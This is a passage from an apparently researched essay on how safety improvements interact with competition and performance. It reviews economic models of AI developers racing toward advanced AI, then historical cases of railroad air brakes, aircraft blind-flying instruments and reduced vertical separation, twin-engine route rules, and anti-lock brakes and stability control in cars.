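With two developers and a 10% chance of disaster, φ has to exceed 0.2, and with five it has to exceed 0.5. Even at φ = 1, safety is lower with five developers than with two, so more competition may help at first and then stop helping. Because the prize is fixed, a lone developer can't gain sales by making its product safer. A real monopolist might, so this assumption makes competition look somewhat better than it should. Competition looks worse if performance also endangers safety. In the earlier example, with θ = 1 and φ = 0, going from two developers to five raises the chance of disaster from 10% to about 12%.

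*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because safety investment is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result for competing firms that build on another company's model, leaving catastrophic risks aside. However, the insurance paper argues that leading AI companies neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes.

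φ explains the difference, because it may be high for some of a product's risks and near zero for others. A customer notices when a chatbot gives bad legal advice and can switch to another. But customers can't see a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in daily use, and most of the victims would never have been customers.

Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may rush to deploy AI when being first gives them an advantage, but may hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. They find that a rush is more likely when the companies' technologies are more similar.

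All of these results follow from the models' assumptions. None of the models measures how a company has responded to a safety advance, and a model that assumes buyers cannot reward safety could not have shown that competition promotes it.

### Races decided by speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to build artificial general intelligence first, and safety makes the result less likely to be a catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. This unfavorable prediction follows from the assumption that only speed helps a firm win the race.

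Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching the goal. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The effect of additional resources also depends on the number of firms. They always speed up development, and can also lower the risk when few firms are racing, because developers then have room for both speed and safety. A cost reduction also leaves a firm with more to spend, so it might do more good when there are fewer firms, though this is a guess from a related result.

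*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race of this type numerically. Three laboratories compete while AI advances from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later system less dangerous, so a slower laboratory is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability.

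When the three laboratories race, they put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that set the same share for each to maximize their joint payoff, they would put 0.06% into capability research and finish in 69 months, with about a 6% probability of catastrophe.

This gap has two causes. First, a catastrophe destroys every laboratory's stake, but each laboratory counts only its own third of the harm that its speed adds. Second, speed improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 12% if winning did not depend on speed, and to 33% if it still did but each laboratory counted all of the danger its own research adds.

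In Gan's model, as in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding competitors makes catastrophe more likely. The probability is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. The papers differ more on what happens when one company holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down too if the company credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with the laboratories' other value, and a smaller prize can make rivals speed up. In the main scenario, when one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%.

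Gan then requires every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. Because of diminishing returns, safety knowledge grows only about 1.6 times as fast. The laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, which leaves none for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would be 4.1% with the same safety share and a common rule on speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, and concludes that the accord may lower risk without slowing the race.

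A cost reduction has a similar effect. If each month of safety research yields twice as much knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 32% if the laboratories kept to their old speed. But they speed up as far as they can, which makes the probability 44%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Gan holds safety spending fixed in these calculations, so they leave out the savings developers might make by doing less safety work.

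The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of a head start so that the laboratories choose a research share of 50%. If the starting probability is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so coordination still helps a great deal, but the gap is much smaller.

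The laboratories in Gan's model also earn nothing from serving customers, who receive only the leftover compute, so the laboratories are willing to drop them entirely when the safety requirement rises. A company that depended on sales would have to keep some compute for its users, which would limit how much it could speed up. It might also gain business from a safety measure that users could notice.

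## Air brakes on passenger and freight trains

The air brake was performance-enhancing safety on passenger trains but mainly a cost on freight trains. Passengers noticed when a good brake stopped the train without throwing them from their seats and let it run faster between stations. Companies that shipped coal or grain gained much less from smooth stops and faster trips. American railroads put George Westinghouse's air brake on nearly all their passenger trains within about eight years of its first patent in 1869, but twenty years after the patent most freight cars still had only hand brakes.

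### From hand brakes to automatic brakes

Before air brakes, the engineer blew a whistle to stop a train, and brakemen stationed along it turned a wheel on each car by hand. According to EBSCO's *Westinghouse Patents His Air Brake*, the brakemen could not all act at the same moment, so cars lurched and bumped into each other, and the train took a long time to stop. On freight trains the men worked from the roofs of moving cars, where they could fall or hit a low bridge.

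Passengers also died because of hand brakes. *"St. George" Westinghouse*, in *Invention & Technology*, describes how the Pacific Express, a New York Central passenger train, came upon a wrecked freight train on a drawbridge. The brakemen rushed to their brake wheels, but the express had hardly slowed when it hit the oil-filled tank cars, and thirty people died. Other railroads were already using Westinghouse's air brake.

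George Westinghouse's first air brake, the direct air brake, let the engineer brake every car from the locomotive. A steam-driven pump compressed air into a tank. To stop, the engineer opened a valve, and the air flowed through a pipe under the train to a cylinder on each car, where it pushed a piston that applied the brakes. But if a hose burst or the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes stopped working.

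The automatic brake, which Westinghouse first patented in 1872, is applied by lowering the air pressure in the train's brake pipe. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air and a device called a triple valve. While the train is running, air from the locomotive fills the pipe and the tanks. To stop, the engineer lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure moves the valve on each car, which connects the car's tank to its brake cylinder. If the train breaks in two, the pipe empties and both halves brake automatically. Freight trains still use this principle (National Academies, *Long Freight Trains*, 2024).

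Better brakes allow higher speeds because a train's stopping distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. According to a nineteenth-century account on the Catskill Archive, Westinghouse's automatic brake won trials in England, and a commission then concluded that trains should be able to stop from 50 miles per hour within 275 yards on level ground. A train with a quarter of that braking force could stop in the same distance only from 25 miles per hour. Air brakes also suit heavier trains because each added car has its own brake and needs no extra brakeman.

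Railroads put this brake on passenger trains without needing a national law to make them do so. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, concludes from trade journals and other records that the change was almost complete by 1877. The first reliable national statistics, for 1889, show automatic air brakes on about 92% of passenger cars but less than 8% of freight cars. Schumpeter's remark that brakes let motorcars travel faster would also have applied well to passenger trains.

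### Why freight cars went without

Speed was worth less for freight than for passengers. Freight cars spent most of their time standing in yards, being loaded or waiting for repair, so running trains faster saved little total time and used more fuel. Managers of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad argued in the 1880s about how much extra speed would be worth, and Usselman finds that they and other railroad managers did not fully understand the brake's economic effects.

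A second obstacle was that railroads exchanged freight cars. A company's car could spend weeks on other companies' lines, in trains with cars from many owners. A company that paid for brakes therefore gave much of the benefit to its competitors, while its own trains included many unbraked cars from other companies. There were also far more freight cars to equip. In 1889 railroads had slightly over one million freight cars, compared with fewer than 26,000 passenger cars.

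A partly equipped train gained little because a car without an air pipe cut off the air to every car behind it. The table shows the effect on an imaginary train of 40 cars. The middle column gives the average number of cars the engineer can brake if the cars are in random order, and the last column gives the number if yard workers first move all the cars with air brakes to the front.

| Share of cars with air brakes | Cars in random order | Braked cars at the front |
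|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.1 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 |
| 75% | 3 | 30 |
| 85% | 6 | 34 |
| 98% | 27 | 39 |

When 8% of cars had brakes, a railroad that did not sort its cars got almost no benefit from them. Even when 85% had them, it could use the brakes on only six cars of an average train. Sorting solved most of this problem but took time and labor in the yard. The first companies to buy brakes for freight cars therefore had the highest costs and got the least benefit.

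Where these obstacles were smaller, railroads bought the brake for freight too. According to notes to a railroad history at Stanford University, 75% to 80% of Northern Pacific freight cars had air brakes by 1891. Western railroads exchanged fewer cars and had steep mountain grades, where a train without good brakes could run away. Usselman adds that common ownership made it easier for several of these railroads to act together. Railroads also made exceptions for valuable cargo. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought air brakes for cars that carried livestock, and in the early 1870s the Central Pacific sometimes attached freight cars of fruit, salmon and silk to passenger trains. By then the Union Pacific required air brakes on every car in a passenger train.

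Railroads had little financial reason to prevent brakemen's deaths. The historian Mark Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that courts usually denied compensation if a worker had accepted the risk, was partly at fault or was hurt through a fellow employee's actions. A worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 before Congress changed the liability law in 1908.

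A rough calculation shows how weak this incentive was. In 1895, by Aldrich's figures, 2.44 of every 1,000 trainmen died in falls from cars or by striking overhead obstructions. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993), a Federal Railroad Administration history, puts the number of trainmen that year at about 158,000. At $200 each, the resulting 385 or so deaths would have cost the industry $77,000, or about six cents a year for each of the nearly 1.3 million freight cars Usselman gives for 1894. Injuries, wrecks and damaged goods added to the cost of hand braking, but a railroad that counted only what it paid for these deaths had almost no reason to buy air brakes. In the earlier model of a single developer, this corresponds to a very low V, the value the buyer places on avoiding disaster.

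### The Burlington trials

The air brake of the early 1880s also worked badly on long trains. The Master Car-Builders' Association, in which railroad officials agreed on standards for cars, arranged brake trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. Godfrey Rhodes of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, who had been collecting his subordinates' opinions of air brakes, chaired the committee.

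Several of the competing systems applied the brakes through the push of one car against the next, and were soon ruled out because of their violent shocks. Westinghouse's brake handled ordinary stops well, but in an emergency stop the front cars braked first and the rear cars ran into them. Usselman explains that air drained only from the front of the pipe, so the drop in pressure reached the rear of the train much later. The committee recommended none of the brakes and invited the makers to try again the next year.

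Westinghouse returned with a valve that let air out of the pipe at every car, which passed the signal along the train much faster. The valve also made each car's brake stronger, which increased the shocks at the rear more than the faster signal reduced them. The train stopped in a shorter distance than in 1886, but the shocks were worse and broke at least one observer's leg. Westinghouse had also brought electrically controlled valves that could apply the brakes almost simultaneously along the train. These worked in the trials, but the electrical equipment of the time was too unreliable for freight cars that stood for weeks on remote sidings.

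By the autumn of 1887 Westinghouse had a solution that used only air. He enlarged the pipe so that an emergency application sent a pressure wave through the whole train almost at once. The wave triggered an altered triple valve on each car, which released air from the pipe directly into that car's brake cylinder. The new valve became known as the quick-action valve.

A newspaper report of November 1887, reproduced by ExplorePAHistory, describes a test on the Bee Line railroad, which had just built 25 freight cars with Westinghouse brakes. The train generally stopped in 5 to 20 seconds, and several times it stopped from 20 miles per hour within half a dozen car lengths. The important change was that the cars now braked at nearly the same time. The brake that failed at Burlington that spring had also stopped trains quickly, so short stops alone did not prove success.

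The quick-action valve was an effectiveness gain for a railroad that wanted to run long freight trains, because no amount of spending on the earlier air brake would have given such a train a smooth emergency stop in everyday service. A railroad willing to run short trains could already have had smooth emergency stops, so for that company the valve was closer to a cost reduction. Because railroads exchanged cars, a railroad that bought the valve still needed other companies to do the same.

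### The Safety Appliance Act

In March 1893 the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. It applied to trains in interstate commerce. After January 1, 1898, every locomotive had to have power brakes on its driving wheels and the equipment to operate the train's brakes. Every train had to include enough braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. Every car also had to have automatic couplers, which lock when two cars meet and which workers can release without going between them.

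The Act let a railroad that had equipped enough of its own cars refuse unequipped cars from other companies. This changed the incentives created by exchanging cars, because a company that delayed could now lose access to its neighbors' lines. Congress also set a $100 penalty for each violation and barred railroads from arguing that an employee injured by unlawful equipment had accepted the risk merely by staying in the job, which was one of the defenses that had made accidents cheap for railroads.

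The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads, extended the deadline to August 1900 after many railroads said that the depression of the mid-1890s had kept them from buying brakes. The requirement for "a sufficient number" of braked cars was also vague. According to McDonald, Congress set a minimum of 50% of the cars in each train in 1903, and the ICC raised this to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

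Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, a passage from an old textbook, reports that the share of all cars and locomotives with train brakes rose from less than 12% in 1889 to over 98% in 1910. The Act does not account for all of this increase. Aldrich writes that railroads began installing the new brakes and couplers after 1888 because they expected higher productivity as well as better safety. But the great majority of freight cars still had no air brakes in 1889, and the companies' requests for more time suggest that many would have acted more slowly without the law.

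### Brakes, couplers and casualties

According to McDonald, one trainman in 115 died at work in 1893 and one in nine was injured. Railroads installed brakes and couplers during the same years, so the fall in total casualties does not separate their effects. Deaths by cause are more informative, because couplers spared workers from standing between cars, while air brakes reduced the need to walk along the roofs. The table gives Aldrich's rates per 1,000 trainmen, with the other causes calculated by subtraction.

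| Cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 (perhaps 1893) | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars and striking overhead obstructions) | 3.25 (perhaps 1893) | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | uncertain | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Aldrich marks the first two figures for 1889 with an unexplained note. His 1889 rate for coupling matches the 1893 rate from McDonald's counts, so both marked figures may belong to 1893. A comparison of 1895 and 1901 is more reliable. Between those years, the death rate fell by 35% in coupling and by 17% in braking. Braking killed about twice as many men as coupling in 1895, so the two declines saved almost the same number of lives per 1,000 trainmen.

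British figures support the view that automatic couplers reduced deaths. Aldrich reports that the death rate in coupling among British trainmen, to whom the American law did not apply, fell by only 11% over the same six years. He gives no British rate for braking, so we cannot make the same comparison for air brakes. Their effect is also harder to measure because the law did not yet require brakes on every car, and some brakemen still had to climb onto the roofs.

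Couplers clearly prevented many injuries. McDonald's counts imply that coupling injured 49 of every 1,000 trainmen in 1893 and 11 in 1908. The death rate fell less steadily, rising from 0.6 per 1,000 in 1902 to 1.1 in 1904 before dropping to 0.7 in 1908. These figures may understate the improvement, because railroads probably left out more accidents in the early years.

### How much safety became speed and weight

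As coupling and braking became less deadly, other work on the trains became deadlier. From 1895 to 1901, the death rate from other causes rose by 1.73 per 1,000 trainmen, about twice the combined fall in coupling and braking deaths. The total death rate rose by 14% in America over the same period and fell by 31% in Britain. *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010) reports that railroads had become America's largest cause of violent death by 1907, when they killed nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others.

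This is consistent with risk compensation, in which railroads used better brakes to run faster and heavier trains, but there are other possible explanations. The economy was depressed in 1895 and recovering in 1901, and Aldrich notes that work became more dangerous in booms, when railroads ran at capacity and hired more new workers. A rate per trainman also doesn't account for how much freight each one moved. If heavier trains let the same crew carry twice as much, the risk per ton could fall even while the risk to each worker rose.

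Railroads do not seem to have used much of the added safety to run trains faster. Average speeds in 1910 were close to those in 1890. Fuel costs and track wear made fast freight trains expensive, so freight speeds were near their practical limit. This was one reason railroads had been slow to buy the brake, and it also limited how much they could increase speeds once they had it.

Freight trains became much heavier, and this growth began before most freight cars had air brakes, thanks to stronger locomotives and steel rails. The textbook passage on Chest of Books calls very heavy freight trains "absolutely unsafe" without air brakes at almost any speed, but railroads could have controlled longer trains by hiring more brakemen, which would have put more men on the roofs. Usselman discusses later economic research that found much smaller productivity gains from air brakes than from steel rails,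 which suggests that most of the growth in weight would have happened anyway. None of these sources gives a figure for the share of the safety gain that went into heavier trains.

The connection is clearer for later brakes. Time's *Air Brakes* describes railroads running increasingly long trains to save money, since one train of 150 cars was much cheaper than two of 75. A new Westinghouse brake helped with this, but a railroad again needed it on every car, including cars owned by other companies, to get the full benefit. Some American freight trains now have more than 200 cars. The National Academies report that the delay between the front and rear brakes still grows with train length, and that railroads reduce it by releasing air from both ends in an emergency and by placing extra locomotives along the train.

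## Aircraft instruments: flying in cloud and flying closer together

In the 1920s, a pilot who flew into thick cloud could lose control of a working aircraft within minutes. New instruments removed much of that danger, and airlines used them to fly in weather that had kept earlier aircraft on the ground. Decades later, better altimeters let jets cruise 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. Airlines used part of both safety gains to fit in more flights, but flying still became safer.

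### Why pilots lost control in cloud

A pilot who can't see the horizon can't reliably feel whether the wings are level. American Heritage's *Flying Blind* explains that the acceleration in a banked turn makes "down" seem to be toward the cockpit floor, even when the aircraft is tilted steeply. The pilot senses a dive, believes the wings are level and pulls back on the stick to raise the nose. In a steep bank this mostly tightens the turn, so the aircraft keeps descending in a spiral.

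Several instruments together replaced the view that pilots lost in cloud. Three of them used a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that resists any change in the direction of its axle. When the aircraft turns, the gyroscope in a turn indicator tips against a spring and moves a needle, which shows the direction and rate of the turn but not the angle of the wings. In an artificial horizon, the gyroscope stays upright while the aircraft moves around it, so a bar on the dial shows how far the wings have tilted and whether the nose is up or down. A directional gyroscope gives a steady heading, whereas a magnetic compass swings about in turns.

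An altimeter measures air pressure, which falls with height but also changes with the weather. At low altitude, a change of a tenth of an inch of mercury shifts the reading by about 100 feet, enough for a pilot to fly into the ground. A sensitive altimeter is therefore useful for landing only if the pilot knows the current pressure at the airfield, which someone there can send by radio. Pilots also needed radio to find their position. A radio range sent out directional signals that a pilot could follow toward the field, and a marker beacon showed when the aircraft passed a known point.

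James Doolittle, a U.S. Army pilot, used these aids on September 24, 1929, to take off, fly and land without seeing out of the cockpit. He flew an oval course of about 15 miles from Mitchel Field, near New York, in 15 minutes. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), a check pilot flew with him, and the flight was part of research for the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics. NIST, whose predecessor developed the radio range and marker beacon, quotes a citation crediting the flight with showing that accurate instruments were the key to safety in near-zero visibility. Many pilots at the time thought being able to fly "by the seat of" their pants was more important.

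Landing was the hardest part, because even this altimeter was accurate only to within five feet at best. Popular Science's *Happy Birthday, Blind Flight!* (2012) reprints the magazine's 1930 judgment that a capable pilot had little trouble flying blind but that landing blind was "another matter". Erik Conway's history *Blind Landings* finds that after two decades of development, pilots still did not want to leave the landing entirely to technology.

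### Flying to a schedule

Pilots without instruments had to stay in sight of the ground, so low cloud anywhere on the route could force them to descend among hills or turn back. Even without blind landings, instruments let pilots climb into the cloud, follow radio signals and come down through it at the other end, so the flight depended mainly on visibility at the airfields.

This mattered commercially because aircraft that could not fly in bad weather could never compete with ground transport, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind* points out. The U.S. Post Office had tried to keep to a schedule without good instruments. Of its first 40 pilots, three died in crashes in 1919 and nine more in 1920, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*. Weather and mechanical trouble caused 6,500 forced landings in the airmail service's first five years (Los Angeles Times,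 1993).

Reliability and safety then improved together. A newspaper report, *Air Mail Completes Year Without a Single Fatality* (1922), says the service completed 92.5% of its trips in the year to July 1922 with no deaths, after 17 deaths the year before. It puts the earlier completion rate at 83%, but *The Memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955), by the postmaster general at the time, gives 78% of trips and 83% of miles. The newspaper therefore probably compared the earlier figure for miles with the later one for trips. By the mid-1920s the service was flying about 2.5 million miles a year, a third of them at night, with one fatal accident and 95% of scheduled flights completed.

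Most of this improvement came before the artificial horizon, so gyroscopes can't have caused it. The Post Office had stopped using an aircraft type whose defects had caused several deaths, and it later added ground beacons and lighted emergency fields. The figures are better evidence of how much a mail service could gain from flying in poor weather. A service with a 78% completion rate could add 22 points, while one at 95% could add only five.

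Instruments also did little for crews who could not rely on them. In 1934 President Roosevelt canceled the airlines' mail contracts and had the Army fly the mail, though most of its pilots had less practice in instrument flying. American Heritage's *"General," F.D.R. Demanded, "When Are These Air Mail Killings Going to Stop?"* reports that, after a series of deaths, the head of the Air Corps banned mail flights in bad weather, and night flights without fully checked radios and instruments. Four more men died on the night of March 9.

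### Halving the gap between jets

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart partly by giving them different flight levels. Above 18,000 feet in the United States, every pilot sets the altimeter to the same standard pressure, so a change in the weather shifts all the readings together and the gaps between aircraft remain. Errors in individual altimeters do not cancel out, and they grow with height because the air gets thinner. A pressure error of one millibar is about 27 feet at sea level but about 110 feet at 40,000 feet. Controllers therefore used gaps of 1,000 feet up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that.

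Jets burn the least fuel in the upper band, and its levels became crowded. According to the FAA's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum in Domestic United States Airspace* (2002), the airlines' trade association asked in 1973 for 1,000-foot gaps there too. The FAA refused in 1977, partly because altimeters and maintenance standards were not good enough and because correcting the aircraft that fell short would have cost too much.

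Work in the 1980s led to a 1992 manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The manual limited the average altimeter error for each group of aircraft to 80 feet and required 99.9% of measurements to be within 245 feet of the true altitude. Two aircraft meant to be 1,000 feet apart would still be 510 feet apart if each erred toward the other by 245 feet. Aircraft also needed two approved altimeters and an autopilot that held altitude accurately. The new standard, called reduced vertical separation minimum, spread in stages.

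| Region | Start of 1,000-foot gaps between 29,000 and 41,000 feet |
|---|---|
| North Atlantic | March 1997 |
| Pacific | February 2000 |
| Europe | January 2002 |
| Northern Canada | April 2002 |
| United States and southern Canada | January 2005 |

The change added a level every 2,000 feet from 30,000 to 40,000 feet, which raised the number in the band from seven to thirteen. Before the change, 27% of flights over the North Atlantic did not get the best route or height they had asked for. The new levels eliminated half of the extra fuel that airlines burned because of the traffic system there. For the United States, the FAA's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum in Domestic United States Airspace* (2003) forecast fuel savings of $5.3 billion from 2005 to 2016, against costs of $869 million. Savings from shorter ground delays were much smaller, at about $800,000 a year. Earlier FAA and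 European studies put the reduction in fuel use at 1.5% to 3%, though *Impact of the reduced vertical separation minimum on the domestic United States* questions their modeling methods.

An airline gained little from better altimeters unless the aircraft above and below also had them, much as a railroad gained little from air brakes in a train of unbraked cars. The FAA solved this by closing the altitude band to most unapproved aircraft from a date when it expected approved aircraft to make about 90% of flights. Owners of the excluded aircraft could upgrade them, or fly them lower and burn more fuel.

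### How regulators checked the risk limit

Regulators agreed to the smaller gap only on the condition that collisions caused by loss of vertical separation led to no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Errors in altimeters and other height-keeping equipment may account for at most half of that. Nobody can check this limit by counting collisions, because on the North Atlantic, which had 2.39 million flight hours in 2025, it allows only about one fatal accident every 83 years.

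Analysts therefore estimate the risk from events that happen more often. They multiply how often aircraft at neighboring levels pass directly over one another by the chance that height errors have closed the gap between them. To find these errors, they compare the height the altimeter should have shown with the aircraft's true height, measured by ground stations or by a portable satellite-navigation receiver carried on the flight.

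By 2002 regulators had about 120,000 such measurements from some 6,000 aircraft. The average error was about five feet, 99.9% of errors were within roughly 165 feet, and only seven aircraft had failed the standard. In a few cases regulators withdrew approval from an entire aircraft type or ordered inspections and repairs.

Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, estimated the equipment risk in Europe at about 0.03 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, about 1/85 of its limit. Total risk, including mistakes by pilots and controllers, was estimated at between 0.8 and 2.0, which was also below its limit. However, the upper figure was more than three times the previous year's estimate. Izquierdo warned that countries were not reporting all their errors, so the data could not establish with enough confidence that European airspace met the limit.

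Defense Daily's *Reduced Vertical Separation Practices to Be Applied to U.S. Domestic Airspace* noted that the FAA issued its 2003 rule without a complete and final safety analysis. The FAA relied on an earlier analysis of the busy airspace between Albuquerque and Los Angeles and committed to updating it before the change took effect. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend. The FAA cautiously left this system out of its risk estimate, so any protection it gives is additional to the limit.

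### Human error and the smaller gap

Better altimeters can't help a crew that is flying at the wrong level. An aircraft 1,000 feet from its assigned height was midway between two levels under the old spacing, but under the new spacing it is at a level that another aircraft may be using. The closer spacing relied on more accurate equipment, but it also removed room that had protected against human mistakes.

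Recent estimates suggest that these mistakes now matter most. The table gives fatal accidents per billion flight hours, for which the limit is five.

| Airspace | Year | Estimated vertical collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2004 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| North Atlantic | 2024 | 33.1 |
| North Atlantic | 2025 | 22.0 |
| Pacific | 2025 | 5.7 |

In the Pacific, ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2025) attributes only 0.22 of the 5.67 to equipment. The rest is operational risk, which covers errors by crews and controllers. On the North Atlantic, the most common cause of risky events is missed, late or incomplete coordination between control centers, according to ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025). Two long events produced 44% of the 2025 estimate there, but without them it would still have been 12.4. In the South Atlantic, by contrast, both estimates in ICAO's *SATMA Activities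 2025* are well below the limit.

The North Atlantic had no accidents in 2025, but this is weak evidence of safety. At the estimated risk, which is more than four times the limit, that year's traffic would lead to a fatal accident about once every 19 years on average, so most years would have none.

ICAO's *NAT Safety Briefing* lists the responses to the 2024 estimate, which include satellite surveillance to catch long deviations and a review of the calculation, but not a return to 2,000 feet. ICAO expects the revised model to give less weight to unusually long events, which may make it more accurate but will also make the limit easier to meet. Meeting the limit was a strict condition for reducing the gap, but the limit has been applied more loosely since.

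The additional levels may also have made some mistakes less likely, because they give controllers more room to keep aircraft apart. *Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (DRVSM)*, an FAA web page, reports that controllers' operational errors in the band fell by 28% after the American change. Some of the fall may come from the change in what counts as an error, since two aircraft 1,200 feet apart vertically broke the old standard but not the new one.

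Researchers are already studying whether aircraft could fly with even smaller vertical gaps between them. Satellite navigation can measure height without the loss of accuracy that affects pressure altimeters in thin air. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues, 2025) finds that 500-foot gaps could in theory meet the technical limit on collision risk by a small margin. Unsolved problems include jamming, false satellite signals and collision-avoidance systems designed for wider gaps.

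### Two engines over the ocean

More reliable engines allowed a similar exchange. From 1953, American rules required most twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport at the speed they could fly on one engine. On ocean routes, they had to take detours, or airlines had to use aircraft with three or four engines, which usually burned more fuel. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for airlines and aircraft that met extra conditions.

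One condition was a low rate of engine shutdowns in flight. The FAA's guideline was about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes. If an engine's hourly chance of shutting down is r and the flight to the nearest airport takes T hours, then the risk of losing both engines, per hour of flight, is roughly

2 × r × r × T

This risk comes to 10 per billion flight hours at the 120-minute standard and 2.4 at the 180-minute standard. It would have been 1.6 if the engines had improved while the limit stayed at 120 minutes, so the longer routes reduced the safety gain by only about a tenth.

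This calculation assumes that the engines fail independently and that the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rules allow. But contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could stop them together, so the rules also cover maintenance, such as limits on one mechanic doing the same job on both engines in a single visit.

### Why risk per flight kept falling

Flights averaged one accident per 810,000 from 2020 to 2024, according to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, as quoted by Avionews. The association's figure for 2011 to 2015 was one per 456,000. The rate varies from year to year. Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety* gives 2.56 accidents per million departures in 2024, up from 1.87 in 2023 but below the 2019 rate.

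Rules that cap risk explain part of this record. Airlines wanted 1,000-foot vertical gaps between aircraft in 1973, but regulators made them wait until altimeters were good enough. No airline could set the gap itself, so competition could not narrow it sooner. But a cap explains only why risk did not rise, not why it fell. If airlines had used up every safety gain until risk reached the cap, it would have stayed there.

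Risk fell because airlines could not use all of the improvement in their equipment to fly closer together or on longer routes. Regulators cut the vertical gap between aircraft in one large step, from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and in Europe this left the risk from equipment far below its limit. They did not let aircraft fly closer together in exchange for carrying collision-avoidance systems, and they tightened the engine reliability standard faster than they lengthened the permitted routes.

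The other possible explanation is that airlines gain little from reckless flying, which is why Trammell thinks aviation followed a U-shaped path. Recklessness did bring gains in the early days of airmail, when pilots who flew in bad weather delivered many more letters on time but often died. The explanation became more plausible as completion rates approached 100%. Fuel savings also seem to have diminishing returns, since the first reduction halved the North Atlantic fuel penalty and even a perfect traffic system could save only as much again. Yet the interest in 500-foot gaps shows that airlines can still gain from flying closer together, so the small benefit of recklessness does not make the cap unnecessary.

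The cap and these accident rates are per hour or per flight, so they do not limit the total number of accidents. If traffic doubled while the risk per flight hour stayed the same, the expected number of collisions would double. The North Atlantic had about 1.6 million flights in 2025, the most recorded there.

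## Anti-lock brakes and stability control in cars

Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control share much of their hardware, including a speed sensor at each wheel and valves that can brake or release one wheel at a time. In the United States, however, anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, while stability control cut fatal single-vehicle crashes of cars by more than a third. American crash data suggest that risk compensation, a common explanation for the poor record of anti-lock brakes, is at most part of the reason. The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from a fleet of taxis in Munich.

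### How the two systems work

A tire uses its limited grip for both braking and steering. If a driver brakes too hard, the wheels lock and the tires slide. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, explain that a car keeps going straight however the driver steers if its front wheels lock, and can spin if its rear wheels lock. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal firmly, and can steer while braking.

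ABS did very well on the test track of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Expert drivers made 494 hard stops in a straight line with ABS on, and the vehicle never turned sideways. With ABS off, it turned at least slightly in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. ABS typically shortened stopping distances by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet pavement. On gravel it lengthened them by 28%, because locked wheels, which ABS prevents, pile up stones that help stop the car.

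Electronic stability control (ESC) also measures the steering wheel's angle, the car's rotation and its sideways acceleration, and compares the driver's intended course with the car's actual movement. If the rear of the car slides outward in a left-hand bend, ESC brakes the right front wheel, which turns the nose back to the right and stops the spin. If the front slides straight on instead, ESC brakes the left rear wheel to pull the car into the bend. It can also reduce engine power. Unlike ABS, which works only when the driver brakes, ESC can act without any action by the driver.

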